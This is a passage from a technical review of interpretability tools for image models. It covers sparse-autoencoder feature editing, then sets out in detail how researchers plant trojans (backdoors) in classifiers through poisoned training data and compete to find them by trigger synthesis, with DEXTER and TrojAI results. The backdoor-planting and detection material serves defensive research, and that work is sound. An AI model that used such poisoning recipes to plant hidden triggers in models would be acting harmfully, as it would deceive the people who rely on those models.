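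where *z_{p,k}* is the feature's activation at that patch, *w_k* is its direction in the SAE's decoder and γ is the strength of the edit. If the activation is 5, setting γ to 0 subtracts 5*w_k* and removes the feature, while setting γ to 4 adds 15*w_k*. With γ = 1 the token stays the same. Adding the change to the original token avoids the errors that the SAE would introduce by reconstructing it. The edit covers only the patches that account for 80 per cent of the feature's total activation, or at least four patches.

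The edited tokens pass through the encoder's last block, and a separate decoder turns them into an image. The decoder comes from *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), which builds on *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025). In the earlier paper, Zheng, Ma and colleagues kept an encoder fixed and trained a ViT to reconstruct photographs from the encoder's patch tokens.

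One DINOv3 feature was active on pale tail feathers in photographs, but it could have represented their colour, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that it represents colour. Strengthening a SigLIP 2 feature added green plants to three different photographs.

RecSAEI doesn't need to search for an optimal image, so it avoids the excess high frequencies that gradient ascent produces. It shows the effect of adding a feature's decoder direction to a token, whereas activation maximization shows which inputs raise the feature's activation, which depends on the SAE's encoder. The two usually correspond but aren't guaranteed to match exactly. RecSAEI also can't add a feature to a photograph where that feature is inactive, because the edit multiplies an existing activation.

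### Do the decoded images help predict activations?

Gu and colleagues tested whether the decoded images help an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict which of two new photographs activates a feature more. They used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and encoder, with five pairs of photographs per feature. The photographs in a pair had similar overall representations but very different activations of the feature, so general appearance was of limited help. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for NABirds, a dataset of bird species, and ImageNet:

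| Evidence | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Top-activating photographs | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| Top-activating photographs and decoded images | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Top- and low-activating photographs | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

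Adding decoded images to top-activating photographs improved accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations, including those for a second bird dataset and a dataset of cars. The smallest gain could be due to chance, but the consistent direction suggests a real, modest benefit when the differences between birds or cars are subtle.

Low-activating photographs helped much more than decoded images. For DINOv3 on NABirds, they raised accuracy by 6.7 points, compared with 1.9 for decoded images. They also require no decoder. Decoded images still added 1.8 points when the evaluator had both kinds of photograph, so they seem to provide some information missing from the photographs.

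For DINOv3 on ImageNet, decoded images lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broad categories make the task easier even without decoded images. That would explain why the images didn't help, but not why they lowered accuracy, which suggests that some of them are misleading. The SAE may be partly responsible, since its reconstruction error for DINOv3 was nearly twice as high on ImageNet as on NABirds.

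The evaluator's gain may also come partly from visual matching. In a smaller test with 200 features, GPT-5.6-Terra had to summarize the evidence in one sentence and make its predictions from that sentence alone. Adding decoded images to both kinds of photograph then no longer helped, with accuracy at 67.3 per cent without them and 67.1 per cent with them. When the model could see the images while predicting, adding decoded images raised accuracy from 69.4 to 72.9 per cent. Gu and colleagues reasonably point out that one sentence can't hold everything in a set of images. But the result leaves open whether decoded images would help people understand the features better, and the study had no human participants. It also had no control with decoded images for an unrelated feature, which would show whether the specific edit matters.

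### Editing CLS features through the patches

The decoder takes only patch tokens, so it can't directly show an edit to a feature of the CLS token. Gu and colleagues therefore change the patch tokens that influence the CLS feature. The obvious way is to compute the gradient *g_p* of the CLS feature at each patch and move the tokens along it. Their alternative first scores every patch feature by

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \big|\,z_{p,k}\,(g_p^{\top}w_k)\,\big|$$

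This score is high only for patch features that are active in the photograph and affect the CLS feature. The researchers keep the highest-scoring features and combine their directions *w_k*, weighted by *g_p*ᵀ*w_k*.

They compared the two approaches on DINOv3 with edits of equal size. At the larger of two strengths, following the gradient raised the CLS feature by 342.5 inside the encoder, but after they decoded the image and re-encoded it, the feature was 18.5 lower than without the edit. Combining 256 patch features raised it by only 99.8 inside the encoder, but 33.9 of that remained in the decoded image. In one example, a bird's neck gradually changed from brown to grey with black spots.

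As in activation maximization, following the gradient alone changes the network's activations strongly without producing anything recognizable. Restricting the edit to features already present in the photograph helps. When the researchers chose the 128 patch features with the greatest influence, whether or not they were active, 96 per cent were inactive in the selected patches, and the edits became less stable.

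However, the combined edits are not always easy to interpret. In three published examples, the same patch feature scored highest. This feature is more active in the background than on the object, and editing it alone changed almost the whole picture.

### What the decoder contributes

Zheng and colleagues trained their decoder with three losses. One compares pixel values, another compares image features from a separate network, and an adversarial loss rewards images that a further network can't distinguish from photographs. The adversarial loss in particular encourages the decoder to fill in realistic detail that the tokens don't specify. With the same DINOv2 encoder, a larger decoder improved the FID of the reconstructions from 0.58 to 0.49, but the score doesn't show whether it extracted more information from the tokens or was better at inventing detail.

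RecSAEI reduces this problem by comparing images from the same decoder. If the decoder always sharpens feathers, it sharpens them in the weakened, unedited and strengthened versions, so the differences between versions mostly reflect the edit. The original photograph's tokens also determine most of the scene, whereas in EnergyDPS the generator produces the whole scene. But the decoder still determines how the change appears. If white tails usually occur on birds with white wing bars, the decoder might add wing bars along with a white tail.

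Edited tokens may also be unlike any the decoder was trained on. Zheng and colleagues warn that a decoder trained only on clean tokens may work poorly on slightly different ones, so they added noise during training to make theirs more tolerant. An edit that quadruples a feature's activation could change the tokens much more than that.

Gu and colleagues check for such failures by running the decoded image through the encoder and measuring the feature again. The activation moved in the intended direction in 64.4 per cent of edits to patch features, although random changes would do so about half the time. It did so in 87.0 per cent of edits to CLS features. They say that control over the features is inexact and attribute this to the limits of current SAEs and decoders.

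The failures with patch features seem to cluster in particular cases. In 63.1 per cent of cases, the activation rose at every step from the weakest edit to the strongest. If both figures cover the same edits, these cases account for nearly all the correct ones, so the method works either very well or hardly at all. Researchers could therefore discard the images for which the activation doesn't rise at every step. They could then test whether the remaining images improve predictions more, and whether the loss on ImageNet disappears.

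A decoded image that passes the check contains something that activates the feature, but some of its visible changes may not matter. To test whether the wing bars matter, one could edit the original photograph to whiten only the tail or only the wing bars, and measure the feature in each version. This requires no decoder, and the same kind of test would work for the sky in an EnergyDPS image.

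## Finding trojans and flaws in image classifiers with synthesized images

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network and that a particular trigger sets off. Trojans are useful for testing visualization methods because researchers know what a correct visualization should show, whereas for most units nobody knows for certain. If researchers train a classifier to label photographs containing forks "cicada", a good visualization of what leads to "cicada" should contain a fork that people can recognize. The test also resembles real debugging, where users often have no images that show the fault and so can't find it by looking at photographs.

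### Twelve planted trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 by fine-tuning it for two epochs on ImageNet with a small share of the photographs altered or relabelled. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Four of the trojans respond to a patch, such as a smiley emoji pasted into the photograph. Another four respond to a style, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to the whole picture. The last four respond to a natural feature, an object such as a fork that was already in the photograph, so the researchers changed only the label. They altered about one training photograph in 3,000 for each patch or style trojan, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each natural-feature trojan. Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class. For example, a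 green star makes the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan but isn't meant to affect photographs of other classes.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools. They gave the tools photographs that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's true location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more with less information. This comparison is loose because the two kinds of tool had different tasks and scores, but attribution is at a disadvantage here because it needs a photograph with the trigger, in which a person can already see the patch.

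### Four ways to look for a trigger

Casper and colleagues then tested seven existing synthesis tools and two new ones. They gave each tool the class that the trojan makes the classifier output, such as "cicada", and used it to look for the trigger.

Four of the tools are ordinary feature visualization. They use either the Fourier parameterization of the 2017 recipe or a CPPN, a small network that computes the colour at each position and tends to produce smooth shapes. The researchers applied each parameterization to the class logit and to the ten neurons in the previous layer that raised the logit most when doubled.

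Two other tools optimize a pattern inside real photographs. In simplified form, they look for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,m}\big[\log p\big(t \mid (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta\big)\big]$$

where *x* is a random photograph, *t* is the target class, δ is the pattern, and the mask *m* is 1 where the pattern covers the photograph and 0 elsewhere. The adversarial patch method optimizes the pixels of δ and pastes the patch at random positions. TABOR, which researchers developed for detecting trojans, also optimizes the mask and penalizes large triggers.

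Robust feature-level adversary (RFLA) tools use the same objective but create the patch with an image generator. RFLA-Perturb, the existing version, adjusts the generator's internal activations to make one patch at a time. RFLA-Gen, one of the new tools, fine-tunes the generator so that it can produce many different patches.

The other new tool, SNAFUE, outputs natural images. It makes ten patches with a generator, then compares their activations in the network's second-to-last layer with those of about 265,000 natural images. It takes the 300 most similar images, leaving out any for which the target class is among the network's top ten predictions. It then pastes each one into 50 photographs and keeps the ten pasted images that raise the target class's score most. SNAFUE can find only what is in its collection, and it can miss some of that too. When the researchers added the four patch triggers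 to the collection, it found only two of them.

### How often people recognized the trigger

Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people, with 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the images from all nine tools together. For each trojan, participants saw ten images per tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. These are the average scores, with the averages by type calculated from the published results for each trojan:

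| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, class logit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, class logit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
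| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Participants did no better than guessing with images from the Fourier method. The CPPN maximized the same logits in the same network, yet 97 per cent of participants recognized the smiley from its images. Activation maximization could therefore find some of these triggers, but whether people could see them depended on the parameterization. Casper and colleagues used a standard library for both methods. Its optimizer sometimes failed on inner neurons and left a plain grey image, so better settings might have helped.

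Visualizing inner neurons was less useful than visualizing the logit. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together represent a trigger and that each also responds to things unrelated to the trojan.

None of the tools reliably revealed the style trojans. TABOR scored highest on them, but its images look like noise. The researchers suspect that this noise happened to resemble the right answer more than the wrong ones, which would explain why 45 per cent of participants chose the right style for one trojan. A middling score for a single trojan is therefore weak evidence that a tool worked. The published standard error of at most 5 percentage points doesn't account for this, because it reflects only the number of participants.

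A trojan's reliability is a poor predictor of how easy it is to find. The elephant-skin trojan fooled the network every time, but at most 43 per cent of participants recognized it with any tool. The fork trojan worked on only 31 per cent of photographs with forks, yet 98 per cent of participants recognized the fork in RFLA-Perturb's images.

### The fork in nine sets of images

The results for the fork differ enormously between tools:

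| Tool | Participants who chose "fork" |
|---|---|
| TABOR | 1% |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 6% |
| Fourier, class logit | 10% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 39% |
| CPPN, class logit | 83% |
| Adversarial patch | 90% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 98% |
| RFLA-Gen | 1% |
| SNAFUE | 71% |

The two RFLA tools use the same kind of generator and the same objective, but RFLA-Perturb almost always led people to the fork, while RFLA-Gen did so only 1 per cent of the time. That is far below chance, so RFLA-Gen's images must have looked more like one of the wrong answers. For the apple, RFLA-Gen did better, with 96 per cent against RFLA-Perturb's 61. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would have no way to tell which tool's images to trust.

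When people saw all nine sets together, they identified the fork 88 per cent of the time and averaged 49 per cent overall, compared with 47 per cent for RFLA-Perturb alone. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools because their failures are hard to predict. This is sensible, although the overall improvement over RFLA-Perturb was not statistically significant.

They also tried to replace the participants with CLIP, which would have made the test much cheaper. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was between 6 and 21 per cent, depending on the tool. For the fork it never exceeded 5 per cent, even though people found some of the same images easy to recognize. Automatic scores from CLIP can therefore badly underestimate how readable a visualization is.

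The benchmark doesn't compare synthesis with looking through misclassified photographs, which is an important comparison for natural-feature trojans because ordinary photographs contain their triggers. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs as in the training set, judging by the relabelling, about 33 validation photographs show a fork, and the network would label about ten of these "cicada". A user who looked at the photographs wrongly labelled "cicada" might notice the forks within a minute. This wouldn't work for the smiley, which the researchers had to paste in, so the patch trojans are a better test of what synthesis adds.

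### The SaTML 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Using ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, entrants had to beat 49 per cent, the score for all nine tools together. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe four entries in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks them.

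RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, won and was the only entry listed as a new record. It fine-tunes a generator as RFLA-Gen does, but also penalizes patches that resemble the target class, because the easiest way to make a network predict "cicada" is to draw a cicada. RFLA-Gen2 also compares the network's predictions with those of a clean model. If the trojaned network confuses the target with classes that look like the generated trigger more than the clean model does, the patch is more likely to show the real trigger.

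FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, came second. It optimizes a patch, uses CLIP to help caption it, then gives both to a diffusion model to produce a clearer picture. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), the caption for the fork trojan correctly describes a fork on a plate, while the one for the apple trojan mentions someone holding "a blue and green object". The diffusion model can make the subject of a correct caption easier to recognize, but it can also produce a convincing picture from a wrong caption.

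Nicolson's TextCAVs, in third place, produces words instead of images. It learns a linear map from CLIP's text vectors to the classifier's activations, which turns any word into a direction in activation space. The dot product of this direction with the gradient of a class's logit estimates how much the word's concept would raise that logit. TextCAVs then lists the words that affect the trojaned network much more than a clean one.

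Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, came fourth. It optimizes pixels directly with few constraints, so that the images don't look more sensible than what the network has learned. They found that maximizing the logit tended to hide the trojan behind the ordinary features of the class, so they switched to a cosine similarity objective. This problem affects any attempt to debug a classifier by visualizing its logits, because a faithful image for "cicada" can still show mostly cicadas rather than the trojan.

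In a separate challenge, entrants had to find four secret natural-feature trojans using any method. They had to name the triggers themselves, which is harder than choosing from eight options.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
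| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

These results are impressive because the trojans worked on only 18 to 40 per cent of photographs with the trigger. A tool can go wrong by finding something associated with the target class instead of the trigger the researchers planted, as SNAFUE did when it guessed boxing gloves for a trojan whose target class was "punching bag".

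Both methods that found all four triggers used a clean model. A clean model is very helpful for finding a trojan because the planted behaviour is the main difference between the two networks. It would help much less with a flaw that arose in normal training, since another network trained on the same photographs would probably share it.

Style trojans remained unsolved. Casper and colleagues suggest in their competition report that these trojans may be too hard for current tools or too hard for people to recognize. Showing participants the real style applied to new photographs would help separate these explanations. If people still couldn't choose the right answer, the problem would be the survey.

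### DEXTER and biases in the training data

*DEXTER* describes a way to look for flaws without knowing in advance what they are. Like DiffExplainer, it optimizes the prompt of an image generator, but its prompts are made of real words. The language model BERT fills in the blanks in a template such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ...", and one adjustable vector in front of the template influences which words BERT chooses. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the resulting prompt, and the classifier under study scores the image.

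The gradient then runs back through the classifier, the generator and the choice of words to the adjustable vector. Choosing a word is normally a jump with no useful gradient, so DEXTER uses the Gumbel-softmax, which selects a single word but passes back a smooth approximation of the gradient. By the time it reaches the vector, the gradient is very weak. DEXTER therefore remembers the word *y_i* that has worked best on average in each blank *i*, and also rewards BERT for choosing it:

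$$\mathcal{L} = -\log n_t - \sum_i \log s_i(y_i)$$

Here *n_t* is the classifier's probability for the target class, and *s_i(y_i)* is BERT's probability for the remembered word. The search takes about ten minutes per class. A vision-language model then captions 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class and turns the captions into a report on possible biases.

The clearest results come from Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER's words for landbirds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and those for waterbirds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", all of which describe backgrounds rather than birds. The researchers used these words to sort the training photographs by background, then retrained the classifier to do well on the worst group. Accuracy on that group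 rose from 62.6 per cent with ordinary training to 90.5, while average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 92.0. Retraining with the correct group labels gave 89.9 per cent on the worst group, so sorting with DEXTER's words worked about as well. *DEXTER* calls the method data-free, which is true of the search for words, but the retraining used the training photographs.

The written reports are less convincing. The researchers trained ResNet18 classifiers to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using either gender-balanced data or data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. Participants rated the reports 4.01 out of 5 on average for how well they identified the presence or absence of gender bias, but the participants already knew whether the bias was there. The biased classifier's report on young faces mentions the bias toward men only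 as a "slight focus", after possible biases in skin tone and facial features that the researchers had not planted. A reader who didn't know about the planted bias would not know which of the three to take seriously. A better test would give people reports from both classifiers and ask them which one has the gender bias.

### Spurious cues that nobody planted

DEXTER's tests on ImageNet are closer to testing for natural flaws. They use an adversarially robust ResNet50 and Salient ImageNet, a dataset that labels each class's most important features as part of the object or spurious. For "dog sled", none of the five most important features shows a sled.

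The researchers took 15 classes whose top five features are all spurious and 15 whose top five all belong to the object. They generated 100 images per class from each prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class:

| Prompt | Spurious features | Object features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43% | 86% |
| ChatGPT's description | 41% | 79% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33% | 48% |
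| DEXTER's words | 63% | 88% |

DEXTER's advantage over the class name comes almost entirely from the classes with spurious features. One would expect this if the object alone isn't enough for the classifier and DEXTER adds the surroundings that the classifier relies on.

To check whether the language model's explanations were made up, the researchers extracted the most important visual cue from each report and added it to the class name in the prompt. The average success rate rose from 65 to 81 per cent. The rate improved for 20 of the 30 classes, including "puck", where it went from 0 to 79 per cent. For "rifle", the cue was people in dark clothing, and the rate fell by 17 points.

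This is good evidence that most of the reports contain something useful, but a cue can help either because the classifier relies on it or because it helps Stable Diffusion draw the right object. "Puck" is ambiguous, so more context could help Stable Diffusion draw a hockey puck. Drawing the surroundings *without* the puck and checking whether the classifier still predicts "puck" would test whether it relies on them, much like the fireboat test in *DiG-IN*.

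SNAFUE has also found natural flaws. Casper and colleagues ran it on a ResNet18 without planted trojans, for 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. In about 19 per cent of pairs, the best natural patch changed the label to the target class in at least half of the test photographs. For example, pasting in a cat could make the network label an envelope as a carton, and pasting in a young child could make it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. The researchers attribute these mistakes to biases in the dataset. The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. When they tried to get clothing labelled as vehicles and other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs.

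### Vision transformers, larger models and natural flaws

Almost none of this evidence covers ViTs. The benchmark and the competition used a ResNet50, and DEXTER's measured results on ImageNet come from a robust ResNet50. DEXTER also compares four classifiers, including a ViT, and labels each class "biased" or "not biased". It labels "baseball player" as "biased" in all four, but there is no independent check of these labels. The experiment therefore shows that DEXTER can run on a ViT, but not whether its conclusions about one are correct.

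The best evidence on larger models comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from a network to the input that activates its trojan. Methods that look for statistical anomalies in the weights became much less effective on large models. But the programme mainly tested whether a detector could tell trojaned models from clean ones, and a detector can do this with a reconstructed trigger that no person would recognize. *TRIGS* (2023), for example, is based on the idea that a trigger leaves a fingerprint in images that maximize or minimize any class's activation. A detector could use such a fingerprint even if the image looks like noise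 to people.

Skill at finding planted trojans may carry over to natural flaws. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that normally trained networks contain natural counterparts of most kinds of planted trojan, including a small patch that consistently misleads a VGG16. Reese and colleagues also found such "natural trojans", which can arise when a network learns a shortcut such as associating cows with grass. They report that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix these flaws.

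However, planted trojans are probably easier to find than natural flaws. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association between the trigger and the output. They also specified which of the 1,000 classes their tools should investigate, and the best competition entries could compare the network with a clean one. A person looking for natural flaws may have neither advantage.

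No study has tested whether the tools that find the most planted trojans also find the most natural flaws. Salient ImageNet would make this test possible because people have already marked spurious features for many classes. Researchers could run the benchmark's tools on those classes, ask people to identify the spurious feature from the synthesized images, and check whether the tools rank the same as they do on planted trojans. Including a ViT in both tests would show whether the generator-based tools still perform best on the models that are hardest to visualize.
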